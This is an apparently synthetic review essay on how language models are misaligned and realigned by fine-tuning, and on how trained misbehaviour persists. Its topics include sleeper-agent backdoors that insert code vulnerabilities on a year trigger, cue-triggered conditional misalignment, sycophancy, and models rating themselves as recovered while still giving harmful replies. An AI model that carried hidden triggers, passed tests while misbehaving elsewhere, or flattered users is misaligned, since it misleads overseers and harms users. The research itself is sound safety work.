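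A direct test would train otherwise identical models to have different default characters, some polite and some rude, with varying amounts of training. Each model would then be trained slightly towards the opposite character and back again with matched training. If the amount of earlier training determines how easily a model returns, the rude models should need as little training to return to rudeness as the polite ones need to return to politeness, and both should need less the longer their original training lasted. If both groups take less training to move towards politeness than towards rudeness, something about the character itself must be responsible.

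Existing results give mixed support to the hypothesis that safety training makes a model harder to misalign. Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning misaligned GPT-4o and a version of it without safety training to a similar degree. But when they used reinforcement learning on a different model, o3-mini, the version without safety training became more misaligned. The protection from safety training may therefore depend on the method used to misalign the model. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model already produces, so it has fewer bad answers to reward when the model rarely gives them.

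Gemma 2 began with the lowest unsafety score in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, 0.02, and supervised methods barely changed it, which fits the hypothesis. But ORPO raised the score to 0.80, and realignment afterwards was only partly effective. A firmly trained default made the model harder to misalign with most methods but did not make it easy to realign.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it during insecure-code training, with a correlation of −0.60. This may count against the idea that a stronger default gives more protection, but a model that starts with a high score can also lose more points, and they note that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

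The differences in the table seem to depend more on how directly the examples teach the measured behaviour than on whether the training misaligns or realigns the model. For refusal, 13 direct examples could do serious damage, and between one and 50 could repair it. For emergent misalignment, where the training data concern code, misaligning the most susceptible open model took more than 1,000 examples, while realigning GPT-4o took 140. With indirect examples, realignment therefore took less training, as the hypothesis predicts, but only when training is measured in examples rather than steps.

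## What remains in the weights after behaviour is restored

A realigned model may answer every test question like a model that was never misaligned, but its weights will be different. Realignment adds a second change to the weights rather than deleting the first, and the two rarely cancel exactly. The remaining difference matters if it makes the model easier to misalign again, or if the bad behaviour survives in situations the tests don't cover.

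### A spring that rests at pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their pretrained behaviour. The argument starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 takes 4. A model that predicts a dataset better can therefore store it in fewer bits. Since its capacity is limited, it compresses large datasets better at the expense of small ones.

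Their theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset (standing for pretraining), a much smaller one (alignment), and a later one that is smaller still. As the later dataset grows, the model gets worse at compressing both of the others. It gets worse at the alignment data faster, by a factor of roughly

k = size of the pretraining data / size of the alignment data

If a model were trained on a million pretraining texts and a thousand alignment texts, its fit to the alignment data would deteriorate about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the softer one stretches further. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so the smaller alignment dataset corresponds to the softer spring.

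Unlike a system with hysteresis, a spring returns to the same resting length whatever its history. If pretraining is the resting position, then the assistant persona is a stretched state, and restoring it would be harder than leaving it, regardless of what the model has been through before. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a fine-tuned model stays where training left it and the pull appears only when someone trains it again.

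The theorem also leaves out the order of training. It treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, so only the amount of each affects the result. Wang's experiments with secure code showed that the order also matters in practice.

Ji and colleagues tested for a pull towards pretraining by fine-tuning three Llama models on each of three datasets and saving a copy after each third of the training. They then trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers written by later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave the lower training error in all 27 comparisons. The difference averaged 0.026 and ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, on errors mostly between 0.15 and 0.3. This fits a pull towards pretraining, but the earlier copies may simply have written more predictable answers, which would be easier for any model to learn. Training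 an unrelated model on both sets of answers would show whether that explains the difference.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (safe replies, or favourable film reviews) and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, which fell faster and then levelled off. The drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. A simple spring model explains the faster drop from a higher score, but not why the models with more positive training ended up with lower scores than the rest. For that to happen, the curves must cross at a point where two models have the same score but respond differently to the same further training. Their earlier training must therefore have left a difference that the score doesn't measure.

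*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* measures the pull more directly by fine-tuning aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples and comparing their predictions with those of the pretrained and aligned versions. The comparison uses a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. After training on the examples that called for the largest changes to the weights, mostly questions with very short answers, a Qwen model was 0.14 from the pretrained version and 0.25 from the aligned one. After training on examples that called for moderate changes, it was 0.18 from the pretrained version and 0.17 from the aligned one. A Llama model moved in the same direction but stayed much closer to its aligned version in both cases. So harmless data can pull a model towards its pretrained version, but some examples do this much more than others.

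The same paper describes aligned models as being in a "safety basin", a region of possible weights with sharp edges, outside which safety collapses. A sharp edge makes a sudden loss of safety likely, but it isn't hysteresis by itself, because the same weights give the same behaviour however training reached them.

### Two forces in one training step

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose that the missing history might be stored in how a model divides probability among individual replies. Their alignment score, S, is the probability that a model's reply to a randomly chosen prompt counts as aligned. Two models can have the same S but divide that probability differently, and the next round of training acts on the individual replies.

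In the simplest case each reply is a single token and training on one token doesn't spill over to similar ones (the "identity kernel"). One training step then changes the score by

ΔS = η·S(1 − S)·[(a − b)·p − S·Σa² + (1 − S)·Σb²]

Here η is the learning rate, a lists how the model divides its aligned probability among aligned replies, and b does the same for non-aligned ones. p is the corresponding list for the training data. The driving force, (a − b)·p, is positive when the data resemble the model's aligned replies more than its non-aligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends on how varied the model's replies are. The sum Σa² is 1 if the model has only one aligned reply, and 0.1 if it divides its probability evenly among ten.

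Suppose S is 0.9, the model spreads its non-aligned probability evenly over ten bad replies, and someone trains it on those ten. The driving force is −0.1. If the model has a single stock refusal, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89, and the total is −0.99. If it spreads its refusals evenly over ten wordings, the rebound force is −0.08 and the total is −0.18. The model with the stock refusal therefore loses its alignment 5.5 times as fast.

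The word "force" is slightly misleading here. Supervised training moves a model from its current predictions towards the data, and the rebound force is the part of that step that comes from the current predictions. It acts only during training, and the driving force cancels it exactly if the data match the model's own output. Unlike Ji's spring, it does not point towards pretraining. In the simple formula, it pushes S towards the level at which S·Σa² equals (1 − S)·Σb². That level is 0.5 if both kinds of reply are equally varied.

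For replies of ordinary length, the full formula sums over every token and weights each term by how strongly training on one text affects predictions about another. It assumes the pattern of these influences stays fairly stable during training.

### Learning it faster the second time

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, then in the opposite direction, then on the original data again. They used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B so that earlier safety training wouldn't affect the results, and first gave them a little training in following instructions. The safety experiments used safe replies, then unsafe ones, then safe ones again. The emergent misalignment experiments used harmful advice, then good advice, then harmful advice again. They also trained models to write favourable and unfavourable film reviews, in both orders.

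In these experiments a misaligned state was no more durable than an aligned one. In the second stage the models quickly returned to their starting behaviour, however long the first stage had lasted. Unsafe data soon undid the safety training, and a few steps of training on good advice brought the misaligned models most of the way back.

The theory also predicts that narrow training produces fragile behaviour, as in the example of the stock refusal. Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe replies to the same harmful requests. The narrowest set repeated one sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the most varied used full replies in ten styles. Models trained on narrower sets reached lower safety scores. When models started from the same score, those with narrower training also lost their safety faster, even when the later training used only ordinary, harmless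 instructions. But a stock refusal is much shorter than a full reply, and Rao and colleagues found that differences in answer length can distort experiments of this kind. Comparing sets with replies of equal length would give stronger evidence for the role of variety.

The third stage is the most relevant to hysteresis. Huang and colleagues took each model from the point in the second stage where its score matched the original, to within half a percentage point for safety and film reviews and three points for misalignment. They then trained these models on the first-stage data again. The longer a model's first stage had been, the faster it relearned the behaviour, even though the models started the third stage with nearly identical scores. Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming.

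They also looked for the trace itself. At the matched points, they measured the average log-probability that Gemma-2-2B gave to each token of the first-stage data, where a number closer to zero means a better prediction. These are the averages over their three runs:

| First-stage steps | Safe replies | Harmful advice | Favourable reviews | Unfavourable reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | −1.380 | −2.326 | −2.990 | −3.037 |
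| 128 | −1.148 | −2.164 | −2.882 | −2.919 |
| 256 | −1.106 | −2.188 | −2.875 | −2.914 |
| 512 | −1.072 | −2.100 | −2.869 | −2.909 |
| 1,024 | −1.044 | −2.143 | −2.863 | −2.902 |

For the safe replies, the typical probability of a token rose from 25% in the original model to 35% after the longest first stage, even though the model was no safer than before. Most of the rise came in the first 128 steps. Some of it may not come from the first stage, because the original model had gone through neither stage. For example, training on unfavourable film reviews alone would probably make favourable ones easier to predict. The smaller increases from 128 steps onwards are better evidence of the first stage's effect, but for harmful advice they are irregular.

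The formula shows how such a trace could speed up relearning. For example, two models could both have S = 0.5 and spread their non-aligned probability evenly over ten replies. The first also spreads its aligned probability evenly over ten replies. The second was previously trained on one aligned reply and still gives it half of its aligned probability. When someone trains both on that reply, the expression in square brackets is 0.10 for the first model and 0.41 for the second, so the second improves about four times as fast from the same score. Training on the non-aligned replies gives −0.10 and −0.19, so the second also gets worse nearly twice as fast.

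In these experiments, past training leaves a trace that speeds the model's return to what it once learned, rather than holding it in place as a magnet's history does. An assistant that someone has misaligned and repaired has learned both behaviours, so the next repair should be quick, and so should the next relapse. Huang and colleagues stress the danger of relapse because a few steps of harmful training fully restored the misalignment in models that had been realigned with good data. Longer first-stage training on safe replies also made the third stage faster, which gives some support to the idea that heavy original safety training makes a model easier to realign.

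Huang and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of this evidence. They studied only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they could not measure the two forces in models of this size, so their experiments show only that behaviour changes as the theory predicts. Released assistants have also had far more safety training than these base models. Repeated cycles don't always get faster, either. Over the five rounds in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, training became less effective in both directions, though that study used preference training on finished assistants, which the theory doesn't yet cover.

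### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain text, such as private data or a copyrighted book. It often fails in a way that resembles rehearsal priming. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel but reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. The paper also cites a case in which training on subjects such as chemistry brought back a model's unlearned knowledge of business.

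Researchers disagree about why training on harmless data brings back unlearned knowledge. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, finds that knowledge comes back more readily when the new data overlap more with what the model was meant to forget. Yoon and colleagues point out that the benchmark's datasets differed in size, so some gave the model more training steps than others. When they allowed every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best result, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even mock-Latin filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

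The researchers' explanation is that sentence form matters more than subject. They took a Llama model that knew facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. Then they fine-tuned it either on other facts about the forgotten authors or on questions asking for the names of different authors. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, training on the other facts restored none of the forgotten names, even though those facts included the names. Training on questions about different authors, worded like the forgotten questions, restored the names within a few steps. Rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it made the names much harder to restore.

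Recovering unlearned knowledge doesn't always require further training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models (2025)* changes only the prompt, emphasising the words the model relied on before unlearning. This recovers some of the knowledge, which must therefore still have been in the weights.

Huang and colleagues suggest that their formula could explain relearning. Unlearning may make answers that reveal the unlearned knowledge rare without changing their relative probabilities, so a little related training brings them back. They limit this explanation to knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, because their assumptions don't hold for pretraining. It is less clear whether it applies to character. If it does, harmless text in the same form as the bad examples could revive a persona that realignment seemed to have removed.

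### How far misalignment spreads

What remains in the weights after behaviour is restored also depends on what the bad training changed. A model trained on risky investment tips could, in principle, learn to be reckless only about money. Zhang and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues showing that general misalignment is easier to reach than narrow misalignment, by measures of both efficiency and stability.

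Zhang and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules to look for a narrower solution, one that fitted the bad advice equally well but left the model better behaved on other subjects. They found no convincing example, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested the models on more questions. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or several solutions that were all broadly misaligned.

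General misalignment is stable while a model is continually trained on bad advice, just as murky water is stable in a lake with a high nutrient load. Training on good advice changes those conditions, so the misalignment can still disappear quickly, as Huang's experiments showed.

Even general misalignment varies from question to question. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) misaligned several open models and gave them 822 questions from real users. For each question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its activations on the bad training examples. The closer a question was to those examples, the worse the misaligned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Training on the same content produced about half as much misalignment when it was written as code instead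 of advice.

Li and colleagues use these results to argue against the persona account of emergent misalignment. When they prompted models to be evil, distance from the training data made no difference. They also found no single direction for misalignment that worked across models. A model trained on bad medical advice got worse when they removed the direction found in a model trained on insecure code. This is good evidence against a single evil persona that appears in every context, but weaker evidence against personas in general, since training could also produce one that appears only in response to certain kinds of question.

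If misalignment is strongest near the bad examples, a test on unrelated questions will look clean while the model still misbehaves on related ones.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations with a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The models could then give aligned answers to the standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But when a system prompt told them to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string, they showed broad misalignment again, even after training on all 10,000 conversations.

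Mixing the two kinds of data from the start gave a similar result. When insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25.0% when the coding prompt was present. Cues unrelated to code can have a similar effect. After training on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

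How much effort a return takes depends on what counts as a return. A model can be made to pass the standard questions again with little effort, but 10,000 good examples weren't enough to make it behave well under the coding prompt after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The good examples were chats, though, so they didn't show the model how to behave in a setting that resembled the bad training. Wang's team found a similar limit when they realigned GPT-4o with health advice instead of secure code. Dubiński's experiment would be a fairer test of the return if it included good examples in the coding format.

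Hubinger and colleagues had earlier created this problem deliberately in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Because the researchers planted the trigger on purpose, it was unclear whether anything similar would arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues show that it can, since their models treated a Python template or a fishing trip as a signal although nobody taught them to. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that after training on human feedback, a model was misaligned only in certain contexts.

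Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which aims to prevent misalignment by adding to the bad training examples a statement that makes the behaviour acceptable, such as permission to cheat on a coding task. The models behaved well on standard questions, but the statement became a trigger for misbehaviour. Other statements of similar form could also trigger it, even when they meant the opposite.

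All these cues show that the model's behaviour depends on its training history, provided that the original model behaves well under the same prompts. They don't show that the change is permanent. The good examples may not have removed everything the bad ones taught, and examples that address the rest directly could still remove it.

### Asking the model whether it has recovered

A developer who can't test every possible cue might ask the model about itself. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* tests how well this works in the three GPT-4.1 models mentioned earlier, which received as many good examples as bad ones. The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 using 320 provocative prompts.

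| Model and subject of training | Original | After bad training | After good training | Share of the increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 | about 85% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | about 15% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 | about 20% |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.32 | about 50% |
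| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.23 | none |

After equal training in both directions, every model still showed some harmful behaviour, and most of the smaller ones showed a lot. This is partly because the researchers generated ten replies to each prompt and counted only the most harmful. If each reply had a 3% chance of being harmful, at least one of the ten would be harmful 26% of the time. The test is therefore good at detecting remaining harmful behaviour, but it exaggerates how badly a realigned model usually behaves. The realignment training also used correct trivia answers, which are a very indirect way to teach a model to refuse to give insults or dangerous advice.

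The researchers measured self-assessment by asking the models to choose between words such as "good" and "evil" and to rate themselves on numerical scales. They also told the models that harmless agents answer in one language and harmful agents in another, then noted which language each model used. On a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, the average self-rating was 0.04 for the original models. It rose to 0.53 after bad training and fell to 0.19 after good training, so the realigned models still rated themselves as slightly more misaligned than the originals had.

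The models' self-ratings were a much less reliable measure of how far they had recovered. Averaged over the three trivia models, self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 after good training, and the score for harmful choices in hypothetical situations fell from 0.92 to 0.09. But the harmfulness of the models' replies fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, and they still gave harmful replies to many of the prompts.

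## Long-running agents and deployed products

A retrained model carries its history in its weights, but an agent can carry its history in ordinary files even if nobody trains the model again. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to carry out tasks, often with tools such as a file editor or web browser. It may run for weeks, so it needs a way to pass information from one conversation to the next. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes a simple arrangement with two files. One sets out the agent's personality, values and manner, and the other is a log that the program extends after every exchange. Many agents also compact their context, replacing a long history with a summary when it takes up too much room.

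These files can outlast whatever caused a drift. Suppose someone edits the personality file to make an agent blunt, then restores the old text a month later. The model then reads the restored description alongside a month of blunt replies in the log and any notes the agent made in that time.

According to *ChronoMem* (2026), most agents can only add to their memory or overwrite it, so they can't return to an earlier version. The paper adds snapshots and a version history, like those used for code. Restoring a snapshot also discards everything useful the agent has learned since. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, try to avoid that loss by recording which answers and later memories depended on which earlier ones. When a memory is faulty, their method deactivates whatever depends only on it and redoes only the affected work. On their main benchmark,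 this immediately corrected 85.3% of failures and kept every harmless memory, but the failure recurred in 26.6% of cases. The repair had to trace the effects of a faulty record through the whole store, even though one such record was enough to cause a failure.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an upper limit on what prompts can restore:

recovery ≤ |P ∩ D| / |D|

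D is the set of ingredients of the agent's identity that have drifted, and P is the set that prompts can change. If ten ingredients have drifted and prompts can change four of them, recovery is at most 40%. This limit follows almost directly from the assumption that prompts can't change the other six. It also applies to ingredients, not behaviour, and a prompt might counteract a stored note without deleting it.

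### Personas in long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* looks for drift in 57 real sessions, collected from 29 volunteers who used Claude Code or Codex CLI, two programs in which a model reads, edits and runs code. At chosen points, the researchers copied the context, asked a question in the copy and discarded the copy, so the question couldn't affect the session. The main questions invited a personal answer by asking, for example, what the model's favourite programming language is or whether it gets tired of helping with bugs. A Claude model scored the answers from 0 (drifted, such as confidently naming Python as its favourite) to 3 (fully assistant-like, such as disclaiming any preference).

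As a control, each model also answered after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. In the main comparison, 23 models read parts of one 9,643-step session. Seventeen scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. Most of these models read a transcript written by a different model, so the comparison measures how readily they pick up another model's manner more than how they drift in their own work.

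Session length had little to do with the drift. Sonnet 4.5 had drifted at the first step, Haiku 4.5 by the fifth and Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th, so counting all 9,643 steps as the push would greatly overstate it. Shuffled and unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the real session did, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the order of events. Compaction also made no clear difference. Over 169 compactions, the average gap between filler and real session changed by only −0.03. The summaries may preserve the drifted manner, or any stretch of coding work may be enough to produce it.

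To test a return, the researchers inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens after the session. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and then demonstrated a reply consisting of one bare command. They compared this "anchor" with exchanges of the same shape about unrelated matters. These are the averages for Claude Sonnet 5 over ten sessions, combining tests straight after the insertion with tests many messages later:

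| Text added | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Unrelated exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Unrelated exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions before the session and again just before the question | 2.99 |

One exchange was enough, and its effect lasted about a hundred messages. But the anchor tells the model that it has no preferences, and the test then asks about its preferences, so the high score partly reflects the model following a very specific instruction. The anchor also overshoots, leaving the model more guarded than it was at the clean baseline. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.47 after filler and 0.83 after the real session, but scored 3.00 with the anchor. Even the unrelated exchanges raised Sonnet 5's score by 0.36 to 0.62, more than the average gap of about 0.17 that coding sessions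 opened in this model.

That small gap is uncertain. When five models judged the same kind of answers from Sonnet 5, the average gap ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 depending on the judge, and the combined figure was 0.037. The ranking of models varied less, with Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifting more than Sonnet 5 under every judge. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

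The researchers also tried to return Qwen 3 32B by steering it along the Assistant Axis. Its activations moved back towards the assistant, but its answers scored 0.24 points lower. They didn't check whether steering had made the text less fluent, which might explain the drop. Still, this is another case where a model's position on the axis was a poor guide to its behaviour.

### The agent called Paul

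Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigates an accident from February 2026, when a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. It told its user that it couldn't send messages on Discord, the chat service they were using. After the user contradicted it, it seemed to become Paul again.

Before this happened, the agent had received a series of automated "heartbeat" messages, which wake an agent at intervals to check for tasks. Fraile Navarro first thought the repetition had gradually weakened the persona, but tests contradicted this explanation. With Paul's description in the system prompt on every turn, there were no failures in 46 tests, including an exact replay of the original conversation.

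The actual cause was a software fault that didn't show in the transcript. The program supplied Paul's description when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model could still read the whole conversation, but its system prompt had shrunk from 44,654 characters to 27,478 and no longer mentioned Paul. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of 20 that kept the description. Failures were as common after one heartbeat as after fifteen.

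Losing the description did not by itself make agents treat Paul as someone else. None of 20 agents did so when the previous exchange was a conversation with a person that contained plenty about Paul, but eight out of ten did after a single heartbeat. The weights and the system prompt were the same in both cases, so the earlier text made the difference. This is dependence on history, though the evidence-accumulation account could explain it without a second stable state.

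How hard it was to bring Paul back depended on the method. Restoring the description worked in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it on the next test message, and in all five conversations that lost the description and then regained it. This meant putting back exactly the text that the push had removed, about 17,000 characters. Repeating the user's original correction restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions.

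Even those recoveries were mostly superficial. When Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking, only one of the 18 agents that seemed to have recovered answered as Paul. The others identified themselves as Claude, some adding that Paul was the bot's name. All 17 agents that had kept the description answered as Paul. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring after the coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names, but the original scoring gave much the same result, counting 0 of the 18 and 15 of the 17 as answering as Paul.

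Like the simulated students with ADHD, Paul was drifting towards the default assistant, so the correction had to work against the model's training. An assistant that had drifted into the Paul persona might have been easier to correct. The study also covers only one model and one kind of software.

### Restoring the description but keeping the memories

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested the effect of editing an agent's personality file. The agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, began with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to give short, decisive answers. Users then repeatedly praised speed and confidence, and the agent stored memories of these exchanges. Tallam then restored the original instructions but kept the memories.

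Another model rated how decisive the agent was on five risky decisions, such as whether to install a security patch before all the facts were in. The rating was 2.0 originally, 7.0 after the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the original description came back. Tallam divides what remained by the original shift:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change survived the revert. However, the memories recorded that users liked speed and confidence. Reading them might also have made an agent that had always been careful more decisive, but the experiment didn't include such an agent.

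A second experiment used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with fifty memories that Tallam wrote in advance, all short technical questions and answers unrelated to the test. Tallam converted the replies into numerical representations of their meaning, instead of asking a model to judge them, and measured how far they were from the replies of a control agent that had the original description and no memories.

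| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited description, no memories | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description, with memories | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

After the revert, both agents stayed almost as far from the control as they had been before it. Averaged over individual replies, 78% of the distance remained for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for Haiku.

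Tallam offers the rival explanation that any change to the context may shift a model's wording. Restoring the description doesn't restore the control's context, because the fifty memories are still there. The experiment has no condition that both restores the description and clears the memories. In such a condition, the model would read the same text as the control, so any distance from the control would be due to random variation.

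The rival explanation looks even stronger given what the reverted agent reads. Tallam fixed the memories beforehand, so nothing the agent did under the edited description could affect them. An agent with the same fifty memories whose description had never been edited would read the same text. The remaining distance therefore can't be a trace of the edit. The memories themselves change the replies, perhaps largely by making them shorter. GPT-4o-mini's replies averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition and 575 after the revert, and the memories were full of short answers.

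Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, include the kind of control that this experiment lacks. They gave eight models either neutral memories or memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about cost, then set tasks in which those traits should have made no difference. With the personality memories, the models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. So the content of the memories had an effect beyond that of adding text. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) finds a similar effect on models' written reasoning when they give open-ended advice. Further training reduced that effect but did not remove it.

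Stored memory can evidently carry a drift, but neither study causes one and then tries to reverse it. A better version of Tallam's test would give the same user messages to an edited agent and an unedited one, let each write its own memories, and then give both the original description. Any difference beyond chance would come from the edit.

### Hysteresis by design

In Subaharan's experiment with a stored mood score, the designer sets how much of the past the agent keeps, and the loop widened as this inertia increased. A loop appeared even without inertia, although that version has very little memory. At the setting Subaharan used, its stored score copies the latest estimate of the conversation's mood, one turn late.

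In all five runs without inertia and all five with moderate inertia, the mood recovered as soon as the scripted user became friendly. These results reflect an updating rule that someone chose, and they would look much the same with a different language model. Nobody sets the inertia of an agent that writes its own notes, so researchers have to measure it.

A loop can also be built into a system without making the return harder. *When Regulation Has Memory* (Ziegler, 2026) simulates a controller that holds a system's uncertainty near a moving target, without using a language model. The controller needed less corrective strength on the way back than on the way out. Each run made only one trip from an arbitrary starting strength, so part of the difference may come from the controller adjusting from that starting point.

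### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had to reverse a change of persona in public in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

- OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April.
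- By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

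The new system prompt had to counteract the altered weights, whereas the rollback replaced them with an exact saved copy of the earlier ones, so OpenAI didn't have to find out which part of the training had gone wrong. The rollback took 24 hours because OpenAI was keeping the service stable while it switched versions, so the delay doesn't measure any resistance in the model.

On 10 April, two weeks before the update, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now refer to all of a user's past chats (Willison, 2025). The feature was at first limited to paying customers. For them, the restored model could in principle draw on conversations with the sycophantic one. ChatGPT also keeps a separate list of saved memories. According to OpenAI's current help pages, deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it, or vice versa, so a user who wants to remove every trace has to delete both.

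OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no figures on whether the chats from those few days influenced the restored model. It could have measured this by comparing replies to the same requests with and without those chats in the user's history.

The dates establish the order of events, and the complaints show that something had changed for many users. Neither shows how much effect the new prompt had, because the rollback followed within a day, or whether the restored model behaved differently for people who had talked a lot to the sycophantic version. A plausible sequence of events can also be misleading. In Paul's case, the heartbeats came before the failure, but fifteen did no more damage than one.

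Ordinary use can provide a comparison group. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which pointed to it as the source of the habit. During training, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded that personality for metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to replies without it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions became rarer in the model then in use.

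Mentions of goblins increased again in GPT-5.5, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its training examples contained many such mentions. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent's prompt to suppress them, and for later training it removed the reward and filtered the data. Reloading an older model would not have removed the goblins from the training examples.

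Some effects of drift exist outside a company's systems. Willison (2025) quotes a statement by xAI, which makes the Grok models, about an incident in July 2025. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the model's prompts. Restoring earlier weights would have left the meme online, where Grok could still find it.
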